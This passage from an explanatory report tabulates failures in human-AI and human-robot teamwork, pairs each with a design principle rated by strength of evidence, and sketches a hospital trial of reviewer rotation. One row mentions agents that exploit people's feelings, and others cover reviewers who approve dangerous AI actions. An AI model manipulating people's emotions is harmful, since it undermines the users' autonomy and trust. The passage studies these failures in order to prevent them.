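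A machine that stops for everyone is also easy to obstruct. The crossing game predicts that pedestrians will take advantage of this, as the men who stood in front of a Waymo car did. Making the machine less obedient would endanger people who have a good reason to stop it, so it may be better to have remote staff deal with the few who abuse the rule.

### Failures, principles and evidence

The table lists the main failures that researchers have found, with a principle that answers each one. The best-tested principles come first.

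| Failure | Principle | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that practised with copies of themselves fail with unfamiliar people | Train them with many different partners | **Strong, but narrow:** controlled experiments with people, mostly in one video game |
| People delegate cheating by setting a vague goal | Make users spell out their instructions | **Strong:** controlled experiments in a die-rolling task |
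| People take advantage of machines that always cooperate | Give agents a fair share of self-interest | **Moderate:** one large controlled experiment |
| A robot freezes in a dense crowd | Plan on people making room | **Moderate:** 488 runs in one cafeteria |
| Reviewers approve dangerous actions | Let software check first | **Moderate:** a company's test of its own product, with obvious dangers |
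| No agent in a team checks the whole result | Name one agent as safety lead | **Moderate:** controlled simulations without people |
| Reviewers accept plausible mistakes | Add friction | **Mixed:** controlled experiments that disagree |
| One agent's errors lower trust in the others | Give the agents separate identities | **Mixed:** in one experiment, trust spread less but matched reliability less well |
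| A person makes a stronger AI's results worse | Divide the cases between them in advance | **Weak:** an association across many experiments |
| People cannot tell what a robot will do | Make its intent readable | **Weak:** small field experiments |
| The operator cannot see or correct what the robot is doing | Design for observability, predictability and directability | **Weak:** success in a contest |
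| Reviewers get tired or lose their skills | Breaks, rotation and unaided practice | **Weak:** an older experiment on returning to manual control, otherwise expert opinion |
| A machine misreads people's signals | Let anyone stop it and authorised people direct it | **Opinion:** supported by incidents |
| A machine gets stuck among strangers | Make it ask for help and show a contact | **Opinion:** one field study of asking for help, none of contacts |
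| An agent exploits people's feelings | Limit how it may adapt to them | **Opinion:** experts' judgement |

The principles at the top concern behaviour that researchers can measure in about an hour. Fatigue over a working week and the loss of skill over a year take much longer to study, which is one reason the principles on rotation and practice are still based mostly on expert opinion.

A hospital could test some of these remedies itself. For rotation, it could randomly assign half of its pharmacists to a rotation schedule, plant errors in everyone's requests, and compare the share each group catches. Suppose pharmacists without rotation catch 14% of the planted errors, about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, and rotation doubles this to 28%. The hospital would need about 130 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by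 the usual statistical standards. It would need more if a few pharmacists reviewed most of them, because one person's results tend to be alike.
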